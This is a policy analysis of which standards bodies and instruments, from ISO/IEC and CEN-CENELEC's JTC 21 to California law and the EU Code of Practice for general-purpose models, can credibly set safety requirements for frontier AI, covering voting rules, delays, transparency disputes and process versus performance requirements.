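# Which standards bodies can credibly set safety requirements for frontier AI

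## What standards bodies do and what a frontier AI safety standard needs

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that a buyer, a regulator or another manufacturer can rely on the result. Shipping containers, children's car seats and the encryption in mobile phones all follow standards. Standards bodies, which write these documents, are mostly private associations, and their standards are usually voluntary. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses the definition shared by two of the largest bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They define a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics, intended for repeated use, on which a recognised body has reached consensus. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained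 opposition on important points, so it doesn't require unanimity.

Several bodies now want to write safety requirements for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They include ISO and IEC, two bodies that *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) notes began joint work on AI standards in 2017. Others are CEN and CENELEC, which write standards in support of European law; ETSI, a European body that began in telecoms; the IEEE, a professional association of engineers; and NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute. Two newer alternatives are a Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act and a standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set up.

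### From proposal to revision

Procedures differ, but the British AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six stages common to all standards bodies. First, someone proposes a standard and has to show that it is needed and that people will do the work. At ISO, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee vote on the proposal for three months. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must actively support the project and nominate experts. A working group of those experts then writes a draft. The draft goes out for comment and a first vote, which ISO and IEC's directives call the enquiry stage. Some bodies send the draft to the public and others only to members. A draft that fails goes back to the working group with the objections. The final draft then needs approval, by formal ballot in many bodies, before publication. ISO and IEC sell most of their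 standards, and these sales provide part of their income.

Revision is the last stage and, for AI, perhaps the most important. Standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years, though *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that a committee can in theory reopen one at any time. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, put the time to develop an ISO standard at 18, 24 or 36 months. In the worst case, a clause that a working group settles early in a three-year project will be nearly eight years old when the committee first reviews it. ISO and IEC have faster tracks, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a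 company to push its own text through.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Standards gain force when other institutions' rules refer to them. The European Union does this most systematically. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform with the law behind it, and the AI Act works the same way. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency often refers to private standards in its rules. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Article 2.4 makes an exception where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that the breadth of this exception leads to divergence in practice. The agreement favours whichever body counts as international,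 but it probably wouldn't stop a government with a serious safety reason to depart from international standards.

California's frontier AI law ties developers only loosely to standards. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year. The first thing the framework must describe is how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The statute names no standard and sets no minimum. On a plain reading, a developer could meet this requirement by writing that it had considered ISO's risk standards and found them unsuitable.

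Two less conspicuous provisions of SB 53 may matter more. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the law's definitions still reflect, among other things, widely accepted national and international standards, so a standards body that redefined "frontier model" could influence which developers the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an alternative to California's own reporting rules. A developer that chooses the guidance and then departs from it breaks state law, so a document with no legal force of its own would become binding on the developers that chose it, though only for incident reporting.

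Buyers can also require standards. Governments make them a condition of procurement, and the International Chamber of Commerce's paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges governments to prefer existing standards to writing their own requirements. In some industries, a few dominant customers demand certification and suppliers comply. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work for advanced AI, because a few suppliers serve customers spread across every sector. Their interviewees added that a certificate for a model that keeps changing might lose its value soon after it is issued.

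Courts can also use safety standards. A negligence case usually turns on whether the defendant behaved reasonably, and a published standard is an obvious way to judge that. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws a comparison with medicine, where expert witnesses still help the court decide what a reasonable doctor would have done, and following the standard does not necessarily absolve anyone. California has written a similar idea into law. As analysed in July in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have a state commission publish both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards" for AI auditors to apply, but would not create liability solely for failing to meet one. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that under the law as it now stands, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of"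 liability, and no developer has to undergo one.

### Process and performance

The effect of a binding standard depends on the kind of duty it contains. A process requirement is a duty to have a procedure, whatever its result, while a performance requirement is a duty to reach a measurable result.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. A process requirement could oblige the developer to maintain a procedure for identifying, assessing and treating this risk, and to record the outcome. An auditor would check for the procedure, the records and a responsible manager's signature. If the developer's own test showed that the model substantially helped the novice, but senior staff concluded in a careful memo that the benefits of release outweighed the danger, the developer would still have complied. A performance requirement could prohibit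 release if the model fails a specified test. The same result would then block the release regardless of the memo.

The hard part is writing T, because the standard has to specify the tasks and the pass mark, the effort and software testers must use to draw out the model's abilities, whether its safeguards are on or off during testing, who does the testing, and which later changes to the model require a new test. If the standard doesn't specify the effort, a developer can pass by testing half-heartedly. A performance test also covers only the danger its drafters thought of, whereas a good procedure might find one that nobody had listed. These are reasonable arguments for process requirements, which make up most of ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI management standard. Independent auditors can check compliance with 42001, but a certificate is evidence of how a company runs itself, and only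 weak evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous.

Legislators have so far mostly regulated developers' processes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that written safety protocols recur in both state and international rules. Under California's SB 53, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the developer sets the framework's thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this weakness in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and proposed giving federal agencies the power to start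 formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. California's government has since moved in that direction. The recommendations in the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, but they are not yet law.

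### What makes the frontier difficult

A frontier AI safety standard would ideally contain a threshold like the one in civil aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led paper, cites this figure. It compares two sets of documents that should have converged by now: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta as they stood in 2025, and established risk management standards, chiefly ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and the standard for medical devices.

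Most of the company frameworks left their definition of risk implicit. Their thresholds were typically qualitative descriptions of a capability, with little explanation of why they were set at that level and no stated link to the likelihood or severity of harm. It was therefore unclear whether a "high" level in one area of danger matched a "high" level in another. The frameworks relied heavily on model evaluations but rarely explained how the company converted a test score into an estimate of risk or combined several scores. Most also used a fixed list of dangers, without a systematic search for new ones.

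The standards have the opposite fault. They supply the vocabulary and a disciplined process (define the risk, justify the criteria, record the decision, reassess what risk remains after mitigation), but they are too abstract to give a frontier developer much to act on. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents. Such standards also rarely include external stress-testing, early-warning indicators that trigger a deeper evaluation, or mitigations such as misuse filters and staged release. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that a future standard should combine the two. That seems right but not sufficient, because neither has what aviation has, a number backed by an agreed method, and merging the texts will not produce one.

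A committee cannot easily write a frontier AI safety standard alone. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, acknowledges that much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies that a standard would constrain. Models also change within months, so a test can be out of date before the committee finishes voting on it. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the standards process depends on experts circulating drafts, arguing over the evidence and publishing the result. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is clearly necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen is itself hazardous. Once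 a test is published, developers may also train their models to pass it.

### Whether it is too early

Some people infer from these difficulties that frontier standards are premature. Consensus procedures record what experts already agree on, so where experts agree on little, the resulting standard is either empty or wrong. A wrong standard can be worse than none, because laws and contracts come to depend on it. Singer and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave society exposed. In 2024, Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but it wrote that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" as standards to test against.

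By June 2026 the company had changed its position. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for mandatory third-party tests in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The company's own models would be subject to the tests. Amodei's stated reason was that the risks are now "clearly here", which bears on how dangerous it is to wait but does not show that the tests have become good enough to carry a pass mark.

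Roberts and Ziosi give a more careful reply, proposing that the traditional bodies standardise "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-understood practices at a fairly high level, and leave "leading-edge" specifications such as test methods to quicker institutions like government AI safety institutes and industry consortia. Their case study was fairness in language models, where countries disagree about the goal itself. Such disagreement is probably milder over whether a model should help to build a weapon, but their point about speed still applies. This division of labour answers the "too early" argument for incident reporting, record-keeping and the basic duty to test, but it does not settle who sets the pass mark. Roberts and Ziosi also note that, without outside pressure, companies have weaker incentives to agree on robust standards against harm to others than on standards that make their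 products work together.

### Four tests of credibility

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* judges standard-setting arrangements by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Its ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, show a trade-off between legitimacy and the other two. A globally inclusive forum such as the ISO and IEC committee on AI scores high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise, while a small group of like-minded governments scores the reverse. For safety requirements, legitimacy needs to be narrowed to the problem of powerful participants' influence, and a fourth criterion needs to cover what happens after a standard is published. These four criteria each give a question to ask about any venue.

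- Can it adopt a requirement that powerful members oppose? Where decisions need consensus, a large company or state that keeps objecting may be able to delay a clause or water it down. The best evidence is a past case in which the venue overrode such a member, or failed to.
- Does it have the expertise? For frontier AI this includes access to test results that developers do not publish. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI, among others, as largely absent from formal standards work.
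- Is it fast enough? The time to revise a standard counts as much as the time to write it, and the relevant comparison is with the interval between models.
- Will anyone have to comply? A law may cite the standard, a buyer may demand it or a court may use it as a yardstick. If none of these happens, a developer that dislikes the requirement can simply ignore it.

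## CEN-CENELEC and the standards for the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC do well on the last of these criteria, because EU law gives companies a strong reason to follow their standards. CEN covers most products and services, and CENELEC covers electrical technology. Since 1985, the EU has confined many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The work starts with a standardisation request, a formal order from the European Commission, and the result is called a harmonised standard. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law (the "presumption of conformity"), but only once the Commission has checked the text and cited it, and only for the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they must prove compliance another way.

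The AI Act applies this system to "high-risk" AI, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It offers the same presumption to developers of general-purpose models, but the Commission has not yet asked anyone to write standards for them. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, has therefore produced nothing aimed at frontier models. Its record is still relevant to them because it is the best evidence of how CEN and CENELEC perform when a major AI law depends on their standards.

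### Who votes and what taking part costs

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN for Germany. A company cannot join directly, but its engineers join a national committee that follows the European one, and the national body then appoints experts to the European working groups. The experts write the text, but only the national bodies vote on it. If a standard passes, every member has to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of its own.

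Under recent editions of the CEN and CENELEC Internal Regulations, a European standard needs the support of at least 55% of the members voting, and those members' countries must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count.

Suppose 20 national bodies vote and 15 of them (75%) approve a draft. If the five opponents are small countries with a tenth of the population, the draft passes easily. If the five include several of the largest countries and hold 40% of the population, the draft fails because the countries in favour have only 60%. Large countries cannot pass a draft on their own either, since ten of them with 80% of the population would still be only half of the members voting.

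A clear advantage of this arrangement is that companies can't vote against a safety requirement they dislike. No single country can block a requirement, but three or four large ones together can, so a company that wins over a few big national committees may not need to persuade anyone else. A multinational with offices across Europe can place experts in several of those committees at once.

The cost of joining a standards committee depends on the country. BSI in Britain charges its committee members nothing, while DIN generally charges the organisations that send experts a yearly fee. For most participants, the larger expense is the time of a skilled person who attends meetings and reads drafts for several years. Large companies can pay for that out of their compliance budgets but charities usually can't, so the EU subsidises four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise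 go unheard. In its reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, dated 12 February 2026, the European Commission put its average yearly operating grants at €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, received €1.65 million in project grants. These sums cover all of the organisations' standards work, of which AI is a small part.

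The Commission's own evaluation, published in June 2025, found that EU money offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but that long projects, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standards still limit what they can contribute. The organisations can argue in the working groups and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and depend on national bodies to support their positions in the ballot.

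### From the 2023 request to the emergency measures

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, shortly after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission sent its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The request left out ETSI, the third recognised European body, where companies vote directly. The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so for more than a year the experts were writing standards for a law that legislators were still changing.

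In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A committee would normally expect to have settled such basic design questions by then. The Commission had also ruled out using the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's rules on quality management, because it found the standard unsuitable.

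CEN and CENELEC had not delivered the standards by the end of April. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one limited to high-risk systems, covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. Those articles deal with data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, the provider's quality management and conformity assessment. The two bodies also missed the new deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

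The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, adopted two exceptional measures at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the measures were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. First, JTC 21 was to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would then see the texts "for information and final comments". Second, the boards allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public enquiry, without the usual formal vote at the end.

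Experts on the committee protested. The boards could fairly reply that they had consulted the four subsidised organisations, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that national bodies vote at that stage anyway. They also called the measures temporary. But the drafting group still changed who wrote the text. An expert from a consumer group who had spent two years defending a clause in a working group could now only comment on someone else's version of it, and might not have been among the few the committee chose.

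The handling of comments is a more serious concern for safety. Normally, a committee deals with objections from the enquiry before the final vote. Under the emergency rule, if a draft skips that vote, JTC 21 is to take up the comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts work on straight after publication. A standard could therefore be published with a test that a national body had already pointed out was too easy to pass. Companies would be entitled to rely on that standard, at least once the Commission had cited it. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but it was under the same time pressure as the committee.

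The emergency timetable was also too late for the law as it then stood. The first high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the boards were aiming for the last quarter of that year. Even if they had met that target, companies would have had to comply for some months without most of the standards.

### The deferral and the first standard

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's first duties for high-risk AI would have started. It postponed those duties, which apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and law enforcement, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it postponed the start by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators gave the late standards as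 a reason, along with delays in guidance and in setting up national authorities.

The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, so the pace of a private committee would have helped decide when a public law began to apply. The final text sets fixed dates instead. This is a safeguard, but a limited one, because the legislators have now shown that they will move a fixed date when standards are late.

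A company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties gains from every month of delay, and its engineers may sit on the committee whose delay postpones them. The gain can also be permanent. Under the amended Act, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A later date lets more systems qualify. A venue for frontier safety rules should not reward its participants for being slow, even though there is no evidence that anyone slowed JTC 21 down on purpose. The late law, the novelty of the subject and the faults that officials found in the drafts are enough to explain most of the delay.

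The first standard, EN 18286:2026, came soon afterwards. It sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, and it corresponds to Article 17 of the Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Public enquiry on the draft |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

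JTC 21 does not seem to have used the emergency shortcut on its first standard, judging by the date of the vote listed in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue from the standards retailer iTeh Standards. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, identifies the citation as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It took almost three years and five months to get from the first request to a standard with legal effect.

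EN 18286 gives companies their first certain route to compliance with any part of the high-risk rules, though its content is more modest than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything." The standard covers governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation and consistency in how a company develops and maintains its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity to that list, and credits ANEC's experts with arguing for clear requirements from the start. Nearly all the requirements in these areas concern process, and none sets a pass mark for the AI itself.

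The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), included annexes that matched its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. These annexes should help a company certified to either standard see what it still has to do. The 2026 amendment reduced the number of companies that need the full quality management system by extending a simplified version from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

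The standards for testing a system's accuracy or its resistance to attack are more relevant to safety, but none had reached this point by October 2026. The European Parliament briefing lists the rest of the series as still in development that month, with no other harmonised standard in place. The set was due that quarter under the emergency plan.

EN 18286 took about a year to get from enquiry to citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will need. At that speed, a draft would have to enter enquiry by around the end of 2026 for companies to have legal cover when the Annex III duties begin in December 2027. Skipping the formal vote would save some months, but the technical drafts are likely to be more contentious than EN 18286, a management standard whose drafters had two international models to work from. The amendment has also given the standards bodies more to do,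 since the Commission is now meant to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The strength of these standards depends partly on who writes them, and two counts of their writers conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined a sample of 143 JTC 21 members. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025.

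| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the counting | An outside campaign group | A task group of the committee |
| Whom it counted | A sample of 143 members | Experts in the working groups, by their own answers |
| Main result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or independent |
| Civil society alone | 9% | Not given separately in the Commission's account |

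The two results may be quite close, although each side has used its own figure as if it contradicted the other. If 55% of the campaign group's sample worked for companies and consultancies, then 45% did not. In the questionnaire, roughly the same remainder was "more than half", which could mean 51%. A difference of about six points could easily come from who was sampled or how they were categorised.

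Consultants are the most likely to be labelled inconsistently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, presumably because consultants often have corporate clients. A self-employed consultant could reasonably have ticked "independent" on the questionnaire, and would then count as industry in one survey and non-industry in the other. Questionnaires also miss people who don't reply. The European Commission cited the result in its defence but gave neither the number of replies nor the share for each group.

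The 9% figure is therefore more informative than either majority. Public officials and academics are not substitutes for consumer or civil rights groups, and a total that combines all of them could exceed half with very few campaigners in it. In a January 2025 letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) replied that far more fundamental rights experts were taking part in JTC 21 than in the standards work for other product safety laws. This is a fair point, since civil society may be a small minority in JTC 21 and still be better represented than on most standards committees.

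Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, because one person who edits a draft can have more influence than ten who only attend meetings. Large companies don't hold all the positions of responsibility in JTC 21. Small Business Standards runs the working group that is writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. Smaller organisations, such as the children's rights group 5Rights and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, take an active part, although ECOS mostly follows the work. But the companies with the most money can send people to every meeting for years, and no published count measures attendance or drafting.

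An outsider would need a list of the experts and their employers to settle the question, and the Commission told the ombudsman that it doesn't have one. JTC 21's online platform, which requires a login, shows only which national body appointed each expert. The questionnaire results are on the same platform. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings are not to reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for, unless the official minutes include those details or the people concerned agree. CEN and CENELEC's internal rules also restrict working documents to the organisations involved. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the committee's work, tells readers that ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body.

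This secrecy would be a particular problem for frontier AI. Outsiders could not tell whether engineers from the leading developers were absent, which might leave the committee short of expertise, or present in large numbers, which might compromise its independence.

### Two court judgments and an ombudsman's inquiry

Whether the public has a right to know more depends on the legal status of harmonised standards. The people who write a standard can keep their discussions to themselves if it is a private text that companies may use or ignore, but this secrecy is harder to defend if the standard is part of the law. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have moved harmonised standards a long way towards being treated as part of the law.

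*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of crushed rock over whether the rock met a standard. The Court held that it could interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. It relied on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for free access to several harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused on copyright grounds. The Court ruled that disclosure served an overriding public interest, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

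Neither judgment dealt with how a committee drafts a standard. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend them to drafting in July 2025, when it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws.

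The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies with EU safety law. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them, because this seemed difficult to reconcile with the case law.

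In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said the quotation was incomplete, because it had also said that it could review the finished standards and refuse to endorse them. It accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting. On access to documents, it argued that a standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone can comment on a draft at the public enquiry.

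This reading is legally respectable, but it has the odd result that the public's right to see the text begins when it is too late to change it. The enquiry partly addresses this by letting people read a nearly finished draft and object to it, and the Greek standards body put the enquiry draft of EN 18286 on its website. But people can't see which options the working group rejected or who argued against them, and under the emergency rule their objections may not affect the first edition.

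The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. A similar rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, when the committee needs their technical knowledge. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Their members sell standards, and it is hard to see how a list of names and employers would reduce sales.

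In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), European Ombudsman Anjinho praised the Commission's detailed response but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

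In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it, and that it was working to increase the participation of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, which mentions the request for transparency but not the finding of no maladministration.

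The Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission but not JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC are private associations outside her remit, and she did not rule on whether industry dominates the committee. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which maintains that the standards bodies' rules of procedure are for those bodies to decide. The affiliations may well stay secret unless CEN and CENELEC publish them or someone goes to court over a refused request.

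### What the Commission can do about a weak standard

The best protection against a weak standard is the Commission's power to refuse to cite it. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit of its AI Office that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or draft. In the past, outside consultants often assessed harmonised standards, and faults commonly emerged only when the text was finished. For the AI Act, the Commission has decided to assess the standards itself, with help from its Joint Research Centre, and used the February 2025 review as a rehearsal.

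The officials work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. These criteria push drafters towards performance requirements, which is encouraging for those who want measurable safety standards. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 fits this criterion poorly because it follows Article 17 in focusing on the company, but the Commission cited it anyway. The checklist comes from a system built for products such as toys and machines, and the officials evidently apply it with some flexibility.

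After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that it falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

These powers only allow officials to reject a standard. The European Commission states that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the result meets the law's requirements. If the committee delivers a weak test, officials can't insert a better one. Rejecting the standard would also deprive companies of their route to a presumption of conformity and give them a good argument for another postponement.

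The AI Act provides for this problem by letting the Commission write the requirements itself. Under Article 41, it may adopt "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can do so if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver a text that doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in place or expected within a reasonable time. JTC 21 had missed two deadlines by September 2025, so the Commission could have argued that the conditions were met.

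In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to write common specifications as a fallback, that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. There are sensible reasons for this restraint. Officials would need to write technical tests for a very wide range of systems, and companies may trust a text more if their own engineers helped to write it. But the fallback was also the Commission's main way to put pressure on the standards committee, JTC 21, which had little reason to fear it once the Commission said it wasn't preparing to use it. The legislators then extended the deadline for everyone.

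Article 41 also allows the Commission to adopt common specifications for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, again only if it has first asked the standards bodies for a standard. It had not done so by October 2026, so for now the developers of frontier models have neither a harmonised standard nor common specifications to follow. The Commission directs them to a Code of Practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

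## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU used a code for frontier models mainly because it had too little time to develop a standard. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. JTC 21 took more than three years to get its first standard into legal use, so a committee starting from nothing could hardly have met that date. The Act provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document describing how developers can meet their duties. The European Commission planned to have one by May 2025, and a harmonised standard could follow later.

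### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened the process to anyone with a relevant interest, and taking part mainly required time. Its first consultation received almost 430 submissions. The opening meeting, held online on 30 September 2024, drew nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups.

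After an open call, the Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, a co-author of *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The first received 354 written comments, according to the European Commission, and the chairs also polled participants live at meetings.

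The chairs decided which comments to accept, and nobody voted on the text. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged whether the code was adequate. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late and a little over nine months after the opening meeting. Thirteen experts drafted its three chapters with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to a Commission announcement reprinted by the trade agency Portugal Global.

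This process was much faster and more open than JTC 21's. Anyone could read each draft while it could still be changed, and the experts' names are on the cover. No company or group of countries could vote a clause down. But developers could refuse to sign, which gave them some bargaining power because a voluntary code without the leading developers would have been worth little.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

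The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety chapter is only for those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

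The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments. A company that signs has to write a safety framework, look for risks, test its model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards. It also has to send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, though the Office can allow a short delay. The risks it considers must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

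The Code's most important requirements concern the decision to release a model. For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

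The Code goes about halfway to a performance requirement. A test result can block a release, but the company chooses the test, the threshold and the margin, so two companies could judge the same model differently and both comply. If a company's model helped a novice build a biological weapon, the company would have to apply the criteria in its framework and could not simply write a memo in favour of release. But it does not have to finalise the framework until two weeks before release, when it may already know the test results.

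The rules on testing are firmer. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Independent evaluators from outside the company must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These are process requirements, but they address half-hearted testing.

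The code sets its own minimum for security. Companies must protect a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, against insiders and against an outside team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A hired team of that size could test the defences, but the code doesn't require companies to pass such a test before release. It also doesn't name foreign states as attackers, so protection against them depends on which other threats the company expects.

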